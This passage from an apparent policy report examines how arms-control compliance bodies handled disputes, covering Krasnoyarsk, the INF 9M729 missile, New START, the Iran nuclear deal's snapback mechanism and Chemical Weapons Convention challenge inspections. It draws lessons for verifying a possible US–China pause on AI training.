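A year later, in September 1989, the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, agreed with Secretary of State James Baker to dismantle the whole radar without conditions. The following month he told the Supreme Soviet that the radar violated the treaty. The Americans had insisted that they could not conclude a new strategic arms treaty while the radar stood, and Gorbachev wanted one. Everard thinks the dispute could be said to have been settled within the commission, with some outside pressure. That seems to overstate the commission's role, since the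 important offers came at the review and in talks between ministers. The delay did little military harm because the radar never worked.

### The radar parts at Gomel, 1987–1989

A smaller dispute began in 1987, when pieces of two dismantled ABM radars turned up near an electronics factory in Gomel, in what is now Belarus. The radars had stood legally at a Soviet test range. The Soviets said they would use the parts in the civilian economy and offered to let Americans inspect them, which the treaty did not require. Washington accepted but publicly charged the Soviet Union with a violation before the inspectors went.

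The Americans went in December 1987 and reportedly found the radars in pieces, as the Soviets had described, but they maintained the charge. According to the instructions for the 1988 review, deployment had begun because Soviet workers had built a base for one of the radars, and it did not matter whether the equipment worked. The instructions relied partly on the commission's 1978 Agreed Statement, which limited where a state could put radars of a type tested in an ABM mode.

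The inspection could not end the dispute, because the two governments disagreed more about the meaning of "deployment" than about what was in Gomel. Announcing the verdict before the inspection was still a mistake, because a government that voluntarily opens a site has less reason to do so again if it is condemned beforehand.

At the August 1988 review, Karpov was still linking Gomel to a deal over Krasnoyarsk, but in October the Soviet government offered to destroy the parts. The two sides agreed on procedures in December, and the Soviets destroyed the parts that winter. The parts were worth very little to them, just as the Minuteman shelters had been worth very little to the Americans.

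### The 9M729 missile, 2013–2019

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Each side could send inspectors to the other's missile sites and keep a permanent watch outside one factory. The treaty also created a Special Verification Commission, which either side could convene to resolve compliance questions. But the right to inspect ended in 2001, and according to the Arms Control Association's *Are We Nearing the End of the INF Treaty?*, the commission met in 2003 and then not again for 13 years.

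By then Russia was working on a new cruise missile, the 9M729, or soon would be. *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, from November 2018, explains how Coats believed Russia had hidden the breach. The treaty let a state test missiles meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land. By his account, Russia first fired the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each kind of test could pass as lawful, but together they gave Russia a mobile ground-launched missile with a forbidden range.

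This made the American case hard to prove in public. The Diplomat (2018) suggested that the United States would presumably need advanced methods, such as intercepting telemetry (the data a missile transmits in flight), to show that both launchers had fired the same missile.

The INF missile dispute moved very slowly. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, American officials reportedly noticed suspicious activity as early as 2008. They raised it with Russia in May 2013 and formally accused Russia of breaching the treaty in July 2014. They called a meeting of the treaty's commission only in October 2016, when they thought Russia might be about to deploy the missile.

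Reif (2016), in *U.S., Russia Discuss INF Disputes*, reported that the session took place in Geneva on 15 and 16 November. Both sides set out their complaints and made no progress. A second session, from 12 to 14 December 2017, also made no progress. The body created for such questions therefore met for five days in the six years between the first approach to Moscow and the end of the treaty. The U.S. State Department (2018) counted about five meetings of experts on the dispute, including these two sessions.

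Russia denied any violation, asked for more details and accused the United States of its own breaches. After Washington published the missile's Russian name in late 2017, Moscow acknowledged that the missile existed but said its range was legal. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov later said that it had flown less than 480 kilometres in a maximum-range test. According to Coats, Russia never answered questions about the longer flights from the fixed launcher.

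Coats believed that the Russians wanted details so they could learn how the United States had detected the missile. He may have been right, although an innocent state would also ask for details. The Americans eventually supplied the coordinates of the tests, the names of the companies involved and the designation of the launcher vehicle. Everard describes a similar problem in the 1980s, when the Soviets asked which encrypted missile signals the Americans needed to read.

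Russia charged in return that American target missiles, armed drones and the launchers at a US missile-defence site in Romania breached the treaty. The complaint about the launchers was the most substantial. The naval version could fire Tomahawk cruise missiles, but the United States answered that the land version lacked the software and equipment to do so. The Congressional Research Service thought the American position was consistent with the treaty's definitions, but suggested that extra steps to reassure Russia might help politically.

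A bargain may have been possible. An opinion article in The Moscow Times (2018) urged the two governments to use the commission to work out how Russia could show that its missile was legal. On 15 January 2019 Russian diplomats reportedly offered to display the 9M729 and demonstrate its range if the Americans would show that the launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. The United States refused and demanded that Russia destroy the missile. Andrea Thompson, the responsible under secretary of state, said that an inspection could not confirm the missile's range.

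She was right that a simple display could not show the missile's range. The treaty defined a cruise missile's range as how far it could fly before its fuel ran out, which nobody can see from the outside. Measurements of the missile's weight and fuel capacity would have been more useful, but by then neither side had any right to take them. Russia showed the missile's canister to foreign military attachés the following week, but NATO governments stayed away.

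Trump had already announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the treaty, citing China's absence from it as well as Russia's violation. Both sides suspended participation on 2 February 2019, and the treaty ended six months later.

Later events support the American charge. Ukraine's foreign minister said that Russia had fired the 9M729 in Ukraine, and Reuters' *Exclusive-Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025) put the number of launches since August at 23. The Jerusalem Post reported that, according to Ukrainian prosecutors, one of the missiles flew more than 1,200 kilometres on 5 October 2025, which is very hard to reconcile with Ryabkov's figure of 480 kilometres.

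The earlier talks may have delayed the missile's deployment. In December 2015 Under Secretary of State Rose Gottemoeller argued that exposure was keeping Russia from deploying it, because deployment would confirm the violation. Russia seems to have deployed it about a year later. Coats believed that Russia had wanted to keep the United States bound by the treaty while building its own force. Inconclusive talks were useful in themselves to a state with that aim, and they could be just as useful to a state secretly training AI models during a pause.

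### New START, 2022–2026

The New START treaty, in force from February 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Its Bilateral Consultative Commission had to meet at least twice a year unless both sides agreed otherwise. On paper, this was a much stronger arrangement than the INF commission, which did not meet on a regular schedule and had no inspections to support it after 2001.

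The two governments stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. When the United States tried to restart them in August 2022, Russia refused, arguing that Western sanctions and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors from working in America. The commission had not met since October 2021, so the two sides scheduled a session to open in Cairo on 29 November 2022. Earlier that month, Lewis and Stein (2022), in *New New START or New Finish?*, asked how anyone could carry out on-site inspections during a conventional war.

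Russia postponed the session the day before it was due to open, and the commission never met again. Russian officials blamed American support for Ukraine. They also complained that Washington wanted to discuss only inspections and was ignoring their concerns, including whether American submarine launchers and bombers converted to non-nuclear use could still carry nuclear weapons.

In January 2023 the State Department found Russia in breach of New START on two counts, refusing inspections and failing to convene the treaty's commission, but the finding gave the United States no way to make Russia meet. On 21 February President Putin suspended Russia's participation. The treaty provided for withdrawal but not for suspension, and the United States called the step invalid. Russia said it would keep to the numerical limits, though this was harder for the United States to check without inspections.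 The United States later withheld data of its own.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Moscow had offered to keep its limits for a time, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. When the six months ended, Kommersant's source knew of no dialogue. In late September, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

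### The US–China maritime talks

The United States and China have never had a compliance commission for arms. Their longest-running forum for military complaints comes from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of January 1998, which at least one proposal for US–China AI talks takes as a model. Officers from both sides hold regular meetings, with working groups in between, to go over dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft. They can also hold a special meeting about an incident, but only if both governments agree. The 1998 agreement gives nobody the power to investigate an incident or say who was at fault. It also has no rules for how ships and aircraft should behave, so the two sides added some in a separate memorandum in 2014.

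The forum faced a severe test on 1 April 2001, when an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island. Each government blamed the other's aircraft. Diplomats secured the crew's release after 11 days with a carefully worded American letter of regret. Officers held a special meeting under the maritime agreement in September, more than five months after the collision, where they discussed how to avoid another but did not settle who had caused the first.

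China has often let the maritime talks lapse when relations were bad. It broke off military exchanges in January 2010 over an American arms sale to Taiwan, and the talks resumed that October. In December 2020 the Chinese delegation did not appear for a scheduled video meeting after the two sides quarrelled about the agenda. In August 2022 Beijing cancelled the talks in protest at a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives. They restarted in Honolulu in April 2024, after Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to restore military contacts, and the two sides met again later that year and in 2025.

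The forum was closed for about 20 months. In October 2023, while it was closed, the Pentagon said it had counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. Talks might not have reduced the number of intercepts, but without them officers had no regular occasion to compare accounts of what had happened.

### Poor design, cheating and bad relations

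Some of these failures came from the agreements themselves. The exemption for space-tracking radars gave the Soviets an excuse that the commission could not easily disprove, and the undefined word "deploy" prolonged the Gomel dispute. The INF commission met only on request, and by the time a party requested a meeting, the inspections that could have helped had expired. Better drafting might have dealt with all of these problems.

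It would have done much less about deliberate cheating. Russia designed its tests to look lawful and then denied what they had shown. The Soviets probably knew that the treaty did not allow their radar at Krasnoyarsk, since they defended it with an explanation that did not fit the building. A right to inspect might have exposed either breach sooner, but either government could still have refused to give up its missile or radar.

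New START and the maritime talks broke down mainly because of outside disputes, over the war in Ukraine and the status of Taiwan respectively. This is probably the most worrying precedent for an AI pause between the United States and China. Beijing has treated military talks as something it can withdraw when Washington offends it. If it did the same with an AI commission, the two governments would lose their means of clearing up a false alarm just as suspicion was rising. A duty to attend would help only if there were consequences for breaking it, and there were none under New START.

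Such forums have a better record than a common criticism suggests, namely that they work only when neither side wants to cheat, and therefore only when they are little needed. In 1976 the Soviets admitted that they had broken the rules on dismantling old launchers and accepted a remedy. At Krasnoyarsk they violated a treaty and misled the United States about it, but eventually gave way. The commission did not bring this about, but the United States had kept its complaint open and stayed in the treaty, so the Soviets still had a treaty to return to. New START shows that a forum can fail even when both sides say they accept the limits.

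The outcome seems to depend on whether the accused government values the agreement more than the activity it is accused of. Gorbachev came to value a new arms treaty more than a half-built radar. Russia apparently valued the 9M729 more than the INF Treaty, which its officials had suggested ending jointly as early as 2005. No procedure was likely to change that preference, but a quicker one could have revealed it sooner, because the United States let eight years pass between the first suspicious activity and the first meeting of the commission.

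## Deadlines backed by an automatic penalty: the Joint Commission of the Iran nuclear deal

The US–Soviet and US–Russian commissions had no deadline for settling a complaint, and a government that ignored a complaint faced no set penalty. The negotiators of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal tried to fix both problems. They set a deadline of 5 to 30 days for each stage of a complaint. At the end of the last stage, United Nations sanctions on Iran would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

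Iran made the deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, on 14 July 2015 with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Iran promised to limit its enrichment of uranium, which can produce reactor fuel or bomb material, and the other parties promised to lift sanctions in return. For 15 years Iran would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% purity, below the roughly 90% that counts as weapons-grade. For ten years it would run no more than 5,060 centrifuges at its main plant.

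Six days later, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* endorsed the deal and annexed its text. It also provided for ending the sanctions the Council had imposed on Iran between 2006 and 2010. If all went well, the Council would permanently end its consideration of the Iranian nuclear issue on 18 October 2025.

### The eight members

The deal created a Joint Commission, whose rules are in *Annex IV*, published by the European Union's diplomatic service, the EEAS. The commission had eight members with one vote each: Iran, the six other states and the EU's foreign policy chief, who also coordinated the meetings. It met every quarter, and any member could call an extra meeting, which had to be held within a week, or within three days if the matter was urgent or concerned access to a site. The Standing Consultative Commission, by contrast, had sometimes gone five months between sessions.

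The commission kept its work confidential unless it decided otherwise. It made decisions by consensus except where the deal set a different rule, so on most subjects Iran could block a decision about its own conduct.

Much of the commission's work was routine, such as reviewing the design of a rebuilt Iranian reactor and proposals to sell Iran nuclear equipment. Members could object to a sale but could not hold it up by staying silent, because a proposal went forward if no member had objected after 30 working days. The Security Council then had five working days to reject the commission's recommendation.

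Complaints about Iran could follow either of two procedures, one for access to suspicious sites and the other for alleged breaches of any kind.

### Access to undeclared sites

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) might come to suspect forbidden nuclear work at a place that Iran had never declared. The deal laid down what would happen next:

1. The agency told Iran the basis for its concern and asked for an explanation.
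2. If the explanation did not resolve the concern, the agency could request access, giving its reasons in writing.
3. Iran and the agency then had 14 days from that request to agree on a visit or on some other way to settle the matter.
4. If they failed, the commission's members had up to seven days to advise Iran on what it should do. They could decide by consensus or by five votes out of eight.
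5. Iran had three more days to carry out the necessary steps.

These limits add up to 24 days, but the count started only with the formal request for access. The text set no deadline for the exchange of questions and answers before that request, so Iran could draw it out for as long as the agency still hoped for a satisfactory reply.

The five-vote rule was the main exception to consensus. The United States, Britain, France, Germany and the EU together had exactly the five votes needed to outvote Iran, Russia and China. After the United States left the deal in 2018, the rule still required five votes, so the other four would have needed Iran, Russia or China to join them. The withdrawal thus gave the accused state a good deal more protection without any change to the text.

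The commission could only advise, though the deal called for Iran to act on its advice within three days. If Iran still refused, another party would have to start the general dispute procedure, which took at least 65 days to restore sanctions. A determined refusal could therefore last 89 days from the access request before sanctions returned.

A state that suspected Iran also could not start the access procedure itself. It would first have to persuade the IAEA that the concern was serious. This probably screened out some weak or tactical complaints, such as those the Soviets had used to balance the agenda in Geneva. But the arrangement depended on both sides accepting the agency as reasonably impartial, and no comparable agency exists for AI.

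A 24-day wait was tolerable when inspectors were looking for uranium, which is hard to remove from a building without leaving traces. But a company could delete the records of a training run in much less time. None of the major public disputes over the deal was about an access vote, so the five-vote rule remains largely untested.

### The dispute ladder

Paragraphs 36 and 37 of the deal set out the procedure for other alleged breaches. Iran could use it against the other parties, and any of them could use it against Iran.

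| Who considered the complaint | Time limit | Whether the time could grow |
|---|---|---|
| The Joint Commission | 15 days | Yes, by consensus |
| Foreign ministers, a three-member advisory board, or both at once | 15 days | Yes for the ministers, by consensus |
| The Joint Commission again, with the board's opinion | 5 days | The text made no provision for this |
| The UN Security Council, if the complainant notified it | 30 days | No |

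Either side in the dispute could ask for an advisory board of three members, with one appointed by each side and a third who was independent. The board's opinion was not binding.

If the complainant was still not satisfied after the first 35 days, and considered the breach to be "significant non-performance", it could stop keeping some or all of its own promises, notify the Security Council, or do both. The commission did not have to agree that a breach had occurred. Hickey (2020), in *A quick guide to the JCPOA Dispute Resolution Mechanism*, pointed out that the complainant could also do nothing, in which case the deal would carry on as before.

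The consensus rule had protected the accused in the US–Soviet commission, but under the Iran deal a case moved forward unless every member agreed to wait, so Iran could not stall on its own. If all the members did agree, they could extend the deadlines indefinitely. The Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The Dispute Resolution Mechanism That Could Lead to the Snap Back* (2020) noted that the deal did not limit the number or length of extensions, and that only the general duty of good faith guarded against abuse.

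### The reversed vote

The Security Council has 15 members and normally needs nine votes to adopt a resolution. Any of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can veto it. If punishing Iran required the Council to adopt new sanctions, Russia alone could block them.

Under Resolution 2231, once a party notified the Council of a significant breach, the Council would vote on whether to continue sanctions relief rather than on whether to reimpose sanctions. If it adopted no resolution to continue the relief within 30 days, the old sanctions would return automatically. Diplomats call this arrangement snapback.

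A Russian veto could not protect Iran in such a vote, because it would help defeat the resolution that Iran needed. Britain, France or the United States could each veto continued relief even if the other 14 members supported it. Delay would not preserve the relief either, because the Council's president had to put forward a draft if no member did so within ten days, and the sanctions would return even if the Council held no vote.

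The drawback of this design was that it gave Iran very little protection against a false accusation. The Council said it intended to take account of the views of the states involved and of the advisory board. But a permanent member could ignore those views and restore the sanctions alone, however weak its evidence. Germany, which has no permanent seat, could start the process but would need others to finish it.

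The 30 days also gave the parties time to negotiate a settlement. If the complaining state told the Council before the period ended that the issue was resolved, sanctions relief would continue.

Snapback could penalize only Iran. If the United States or a European government broke the deal, the Security Council had no suspended sanctions against it to restore, and Iran's remedy was to stop meeting its own commitments. Iran had stated that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds for doing the same. A complainant that triggered snapback therefore had to expect Iran to stop observing the nuclear limits.

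### The American exit and the snapback attempt of 2020

The first serious breakdown came from the United States, which snapback could not penalize. On 8 May 2018 President Trump took the country out of the deal, and his government restored its own sanctions on Iran.

Iran says that it responded by starting the dispute procedure two days later. The Iranian Mission to the IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) reproduces a letter in which Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi wrote that the commission met at the level of senior officials on 25 May 2018 and at the level of ministers on 6 July. At the second meeting, the Europeans made 11 commitments to soften the effect of the American sanctions, but Araghchi wrote that they had not meaningfully fulfilled any of them. According to Araghchi, the EU's foreign policy chief had given a different history,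 counting only two formal uses of the procedure, by the Europeans in January 2020 and by Iran in July 2020.

Whichever account is right, the dispute process could do little for Iran. The United States, which had done most of the damage, no longer attended the commission, and the remaining members could not lift American sanctions. In May 2019 Iran announced that it would stop carrying out some of its commitments.

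In August 2020, two years after leaving the deal, the United States tried to use snapback. Resolution 2231 gave the attempt some support because it listed the United States by name among the "JCPOA participants". But the other Council members widely dismissed the attempt because the United States was no longer a participant, according to *Iran* (2025), a briefing from Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council.

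Their position was sensible, because a party that has abandoned its own obligations should not be able to enforce everyone else's. But the resolution had not dealt with this case, and an automatic penalty works only if the other members agree that it has been properly triggered.

### The European complaint, January 2020

France, Germany and the United Kingdom (the E3) referred Iran's breaches to the Joint Commission on 14 January 2020. The commission had 15 days to resolve the matter. According to Iran Watch's *JCPOA Dispute Resolution Mechanism*, the commission extended the discussion on 23 January, then extended it indefinitely on 4 February.

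The E3's *Lettre datée du 28 août 2025* (2025), a letter to the Security Council, gives the European account of the next five years. The participants had agreed that such complex issues needed more time. The commission met on 26 February 2020 and noted serious concerns about Iran's nuclear commitments. That June the Europeans asked for a ministerial meeting, which took place in December. Talks in 2021 and 2022 were meant to bring Iran and the United States back into compliance, but Iran twice rejected texts from the EU coordinator. Araghchi blamed the failure on American intransigence and European attempts to bring in unrelated matters.

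Russia denied that the complaint had ever entered the procedure. Its foreign ministry argued in the Russian Mission to the UN's *Letter dated 29 August 2025* (2025) that the commission had never met to consider the complaint. Iran said that Iran, Russia and China had all rejected it. Security Council Report, a neutral source, said the Europeans had suspended the process, which is not quite the same as extending it.

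The Russian claim is hard to reconcile with the record. The EU coordinator publicly acknowledged the complaint on the day it arrived, and six weeks later the commission discussed just the subjects the complaint had raised. Yet the European letter cites no commission decision ending the first stage and does not mention an advisory board. The parties had let a 15-day stage turn into years of ordinary diplomacy, and nobody had clearly recorded where the formal complaint stood. A dated notice from the coordinator at the end of each stage would have prevented much of the later argument.

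Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium grew about 23-fold in the meantime. The E3's letter, citing IAEA reports, put it at 372 kilograms in November 2019, shortly before the complaint. By May 2025 it was 8,413 kilograms. About 409 kilograms of this was enriched to 60% purity, more than nine times the quantity from which the IAEA thinks a state might be able to make a bomb. The ladder did not require Iran to stop enriching while the others considered the complaint.

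### Snapback, August and September 2025

By the summer of 2025 the Europeans were about to lose the right to use snapback, because Resolution 2231 was due to expire on 18 October. According to Security Council Report, they also wanted to finish the process before Russia took over the Council's presidency that month.

Meanwhile, the nuclear programme had become much harder to monitor. In June the IAEA's board found that Iran was not complying with its obligation to let the agency account for its nuclear material. Israel and the United States then bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency, and inspectors lost access to the sites. The Europeans offered to postpone the October deadline if Iran restored access, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with Washington, but Iran did not take up the offer.

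The E3 notified the Council on 28 August, which started the 30-day period. South Korea, which held the presidency in September, introduced the required draft on 8 September but did not immediately schedule a vote, according to Security Council Report (2025).

The vote came on 19 September. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* records four votes for continued relief (Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia), nine against and two abstentions. The draft failed for lack of support, not because of a veto. Reversing the question still mattered, because Russia or China could have vetoed an ordinary resolution to impose sanctions on Iran, even though nine votes would have been just enough to pass it.

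Russia and China tried once more to gain time with a draft that would have extended the deal and Resolution 2231 by six months. The Council rejected it on 26 September by the same margin, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. Two days later the 30 days had run out and, in the view of the Europeans and most of the Council, six earlier sanctions resolutions were back in force.

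### The objections

Russia's main legal objection was that the Europeans had gone to the Security Council without first exhausting the required procedure in the Joint Commission. The British representative answered that Resolution 2231 required only a notification from a participant that believed there was a significant breach.

Each side had a text to support it. Under the deal, the notification should describe the complainant's good-faith efforts to exhaust the procedure. The resolution, which is the text that binds UN members, only "encourages" the parties to use the procedure and attaches no such condition to the notification. The Europeans seem to have had the better case. They had made a complaint, the commission had discussed it, and ministers had met. It would be odd if they had lost the right to go further because they were willing to wait.

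Iran and Russia also argued that the E3 had broken the deal themselves and so had lost any right to enforce it. The E3 had kept sanctions they were due to lift in October 2023, and their attempts to preserve trade with Iran had achieved very little. The E3 replied that they had kept the sanctions because Iran was already breaking the nuclear limits. Iran described its own breaches as a lawful remedy for the failures of 2018 and called the E3's complaint a "remedy for remedy".

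This objection resembles the one that defeated the American attempt in 2020, but it is weaker because the Europeans had stayed in the deal and continued to attend, whereas the United States had announced that it was leaving. If a counter-accusation were enough to disqualify a complainant, almost any accused state could escape, because both sides fall short in most long disputes. An AI agreement could reduce the problem by stating exactly when a party loses the right to complain, for instance when it gives formal notice of withdrawal.

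China put more emphasis on how the crisis had begun. Its representative told the Council that the American withdrawal had deprived Iran of the deal's economic benefits and left it no choice but to scale back compliance. That is a fair account of the sequence, though the claim that Iran had no choice is an exaggeration. The account also leaves open whether the snapback procedure was valid.

### After the sanctions returned

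The reversed vote stopped Russia and China from blocking the return of sanctions, but the Council's ordinary rules applied to almost everything that followed. The reinstated resolutions called for a sanctions committee and a panel of experts to report on violations. Choosing their chairs and members and making their working decisions required either consensus or a Council resolution, which a permanent member could veto.

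Russia, China and Iran maintained that snapback had never legally happened and that Resolution 2231 had expired on schedule. The E3's *Letter dated 20 November 2025* (2025) rejected this and noted that the UN Secretariat had already notified all member states of the renewal and put the list of sanctions targets back online. Under the European reading, Iran now had to suspend enrichment completely, a stricter demand than any in the 2015 deal.

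The dispute spread to the Council's other work. In March 2026 China and Russia held up its whole monthly programme because it included a briefing on the Iran committee, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). In April they turned down the candidates for the expert panel. By August the Council had gone a record eight months without agreeing on who would lead its committees that year, as Massoud (2026) reported in *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*.

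By then, war had overtaken the diplomacy. The United States and Israel began new strikes on Iran in February 2026, and Iran retaliated across the region. A ceasefire in April held off further large-scale fighting, but the IAEA's monitoring in Iran still needed to be restored in June.

On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted to refer Iran to the Security Council for breaching its nuclear obligations. The next day, Russia and China opposed a push to revive the sanctions committee (Massoud, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*, 2026). A week later they vetoed an extension of the expert panel's mandate that 11 members supported. The Council had gone without an expert panel on Iran for the past year because it had to appoint the experts by consensus and could not agree on them (Nichols, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions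 on Iran*, 2026). The mandate was due to run out on 26 September (Anadolu, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*, 2026). On 1 October the United States was pressing for a new multilateral body to monitor the sanctions instead (Massoud, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*, 2026).

A penalty that two major powers refuse to recognise can still hurt, since other governments, banks and shipping companies may observe it, but it is much weaker than the one the negotiators designed. One of those powers is China, a likely party to any AI pause. China accepted an automatic penalty against Iran in 2015, then denied that it had taken effect when the Europeans triggered it. It might be at least as reluctant to accept such a penalty against itself.

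### What the deadlines achieved

Under the deal's text, a dispute would reach the Security Council in 35 days, and sanctions would return 30 days later. The first stage actually took 2,053 days, from 14 January 2020 to 28 August 2025, while the second took the planned 30.

The difference was in who could stop the deadline. The commission could extend it indefinitely if nobody objected, and in 2020 the complainants themselves wanted more time. Once the case was before the Council, only a Council resolution or a declaration by the complainants that the issue was resolved could stop the deadline, and neither came. An AI agreement might therefore need a maximum deadline that the parties could not extend even by consensus, though this could force a confrontation when both sides would rather keep talking.

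The Europeans finally acted because their right to use snapback was about to expire. That deadline was poorly suited to catching a breach early, because its date was fixed in advance regardless of Iran's conduct. If Resolution 2231 had run for 15 years instead of 10, the complaint could plausibly have stayed open for another five.

During the final 30 days, in September 2025, Iran signed an agreement with the IAEA on resuming cooperation, which several Council members welcomed. The Europeans judged that Iran had still not done enough. It is difficult to say how much of the concession was due to the deadline, because Iran had also been bombed in June. The episode still suggests that a deadline backed by a penalty can get an accused government to offer something, even late in a dispute.

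The delay of 2020 fits a more general objection to snapback, which is that parties will be reluctant to start a procedure if its only strong penalty is likely to destroy the agreement. Hickey warned at the time that the return of UN sanctions would effectively collapse the deal. The Europeans described their complaint as an attempt to resolve the impasse "while preserving the agreement". They did not want to use the penalty and Iran probably knew this, so it had limited value as a threat.

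The record does not prove the objection. The Europeans may also have waited because they thought the United States was mainly to blame, or because a new American president might rejoin the deal after the November 2020 election. Snapback was also not their only option, because the text allowed a complainant to stop performing its own commitments "in part". They did roughly this in 2023 by keeping sanctions in place, but Iran and Russia treated that as a new European breach, and the sanctions did not reduce the stockpile.

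The threat may also have worked better before 2018. The IAEA's reports of Iranian breaches date from July 2019, more than a year after the United States left the deal. Iran had more to lose from the return of UN sanctions while it was still getting most of the deal's economic benefits than after American sanctions had taken much of them away.

An AI pause between the United States and China would probably suffer from the same reluctance. Neither country is under suspended UN sanctions, and each could veto new ones, so the obvious penalty for cheating would be for the other side to resume training. That would end the pause, just as snapback ended the Iran deal. A government with moderately good evidence might well hold back, as the Europeans did, while the suspected training continued. The Iran deal's procedure also allowed 35 days before the Security Council stage, even without extensions,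 which is longer than the 29-day run in the earlier example.

Smaller penalties might make it easier to complain early. For instance, the accusing state could be allowed to restart limited training, or the accused state could have to shut down part of a suspected cluster until inspectors had seen it. The two governments would need to agree on these steps in advance and promise not to treat them as violations. The Iran deal permitted partial responses but did not specify which ones were acceptable, and each side called the other's a breach.

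## Inspection on demand: the Chemical Weapons Convention

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the automatic step is an inspection, whereas in the Iran deal it was a penalty. Any member can demand that inspectors visit any place in another member's territory, and the inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the treaty's Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. A procedure like this would serve a government that had spotted a suspicious data centre very well. But no government had requested such an inspection under the convention by July 2025, 28 years after it came into force.

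### The organisation and its council

The convention bans chemical weapons outright, including making or keeping them. It came into force on 29 April 1997 and had 193 members in December 2025, according to SIPRI's *Chemical weapons and security threats*. The United States, Russia, China and Iran all belong.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, implements the convention and serves as both inspectorate and compliance commission. Its Technical Secretariat, under a Director-General, employs the inspectors. Its 41-member Executive Council, which the full membership elects by region for two-year terms, deals with doubts about compliance. All the members meet in an annual conference, which can suspend a member's rights.

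The OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* requires the votes of two thirds of all Council members, or 28, for a substantive decision, and an accused state has no veto.

Inspectors routinely visit the weapons sites and chemical plants that members have declared. These visits can expose false declarations, but members have to rely on Article IX to find undeclared plants.

### From a question to an inspection

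Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which at least one draft AI agreement takes as a model, gives members several ways to pursue doubts about another member's compliance. The text is in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*.

1. It can send the other state a clarification request. The other state must reply within 10 days, with enough information to answer the doubt and an explanation of how the information resolves it.
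2. It can ask the Executive Council to obtain the answer. The Council forwards the request within 24 hours, and the accused state again has 10 days. If the reply is inadequate, the requesting state can ask for more, and the Council may have the Director-General set up a group of experts to examine the evidence. A requesting state that is still unsatisfied can demand a special session of the Council.
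3. It can seek a special session of all the members if its doubt remains 60 days after it went to the Council, or earlier if the matter is urgent. A third of the members must support the request.
4. It can request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to the suspected site.

States "should, whenever possible" try to talk first, but they can go straight to an inspection. A state under suspicion can also ask the Council to help resolve the suspicion, an option that the Standing Consultative Commission's charter did not explicitly include.

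### The timetable of a challenge inspection

The request must identify the site, specify the rules the other state may have broken, and include "all appropriate information" behind the suspicion. The time limits below come from Article IX and Part X of the convention's Verification Annex, which is in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. "Arrival" means the team's arrival at the airport or other point of entry.

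| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The Director-General acknowledges the request | 1 hour after receiving it |
| The Council can vote to stop the inspection | Up to 12 hours after receiving the request |
| The host learns which site the team will visit | At least 12 hours before arrival |
| The host starts recording vehicles that leave the site | 12 hours after arrival |
| The host accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another | 24 hours after arrival |
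| The host brings the team to the perimeter | 36 hours after arrival |
| Talks about the perimeter end | 72 hours after the team reaches the site |
| The host gives access inside the perimeter | 108 hours after arrival |
| The inspection ends | After 84 hours, unless the host agrees to more |
| The team submits a preliminary report | 72 hours after returning to base |
| The host sees a draft of the final report | 20 days after the inspection |
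| The team submits the final report | 30 days after the inspection |

With the minimum notice, a host that used all the time allowed would have to open the site five days after learning of the request, compared with 24 days under the Iran deal. The inspectors would be gone after eight and a half days, and their preliminary report would follow about three days after their return. That report could come soon enough to catch the 29-day training run in the earlier example if the accuser acted early in the run, but the final report would probably come too late.

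Much of the permitted delay is for negotiating the perimeter. The accuser draws a line at least 10 metres outside any building. The host can propose a different line, but it must enclose the whole area the accuser asked for. If they still disagree after 72 hours, the host's line is used.

The inspectors can work while this argument goes on. In a band up to 50 metres wide outside the perimeter, they can take samples of air, soil and waste water, and they can log and photograph departing vehicles. They can also check departing trucks, but not private cars or people on foot. This is a sensible compromise for chemical weapons, because a production line is too large for a person to carry out. It would do little to stop somebody from taking out a hard drive, and nothing to stop a transfer of files by cable.

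No inspector may be a citizen of the accusing or the accused state. The accusing state can propose an observer, and if the accused state refuses to admit that person, the final report records the refusal.

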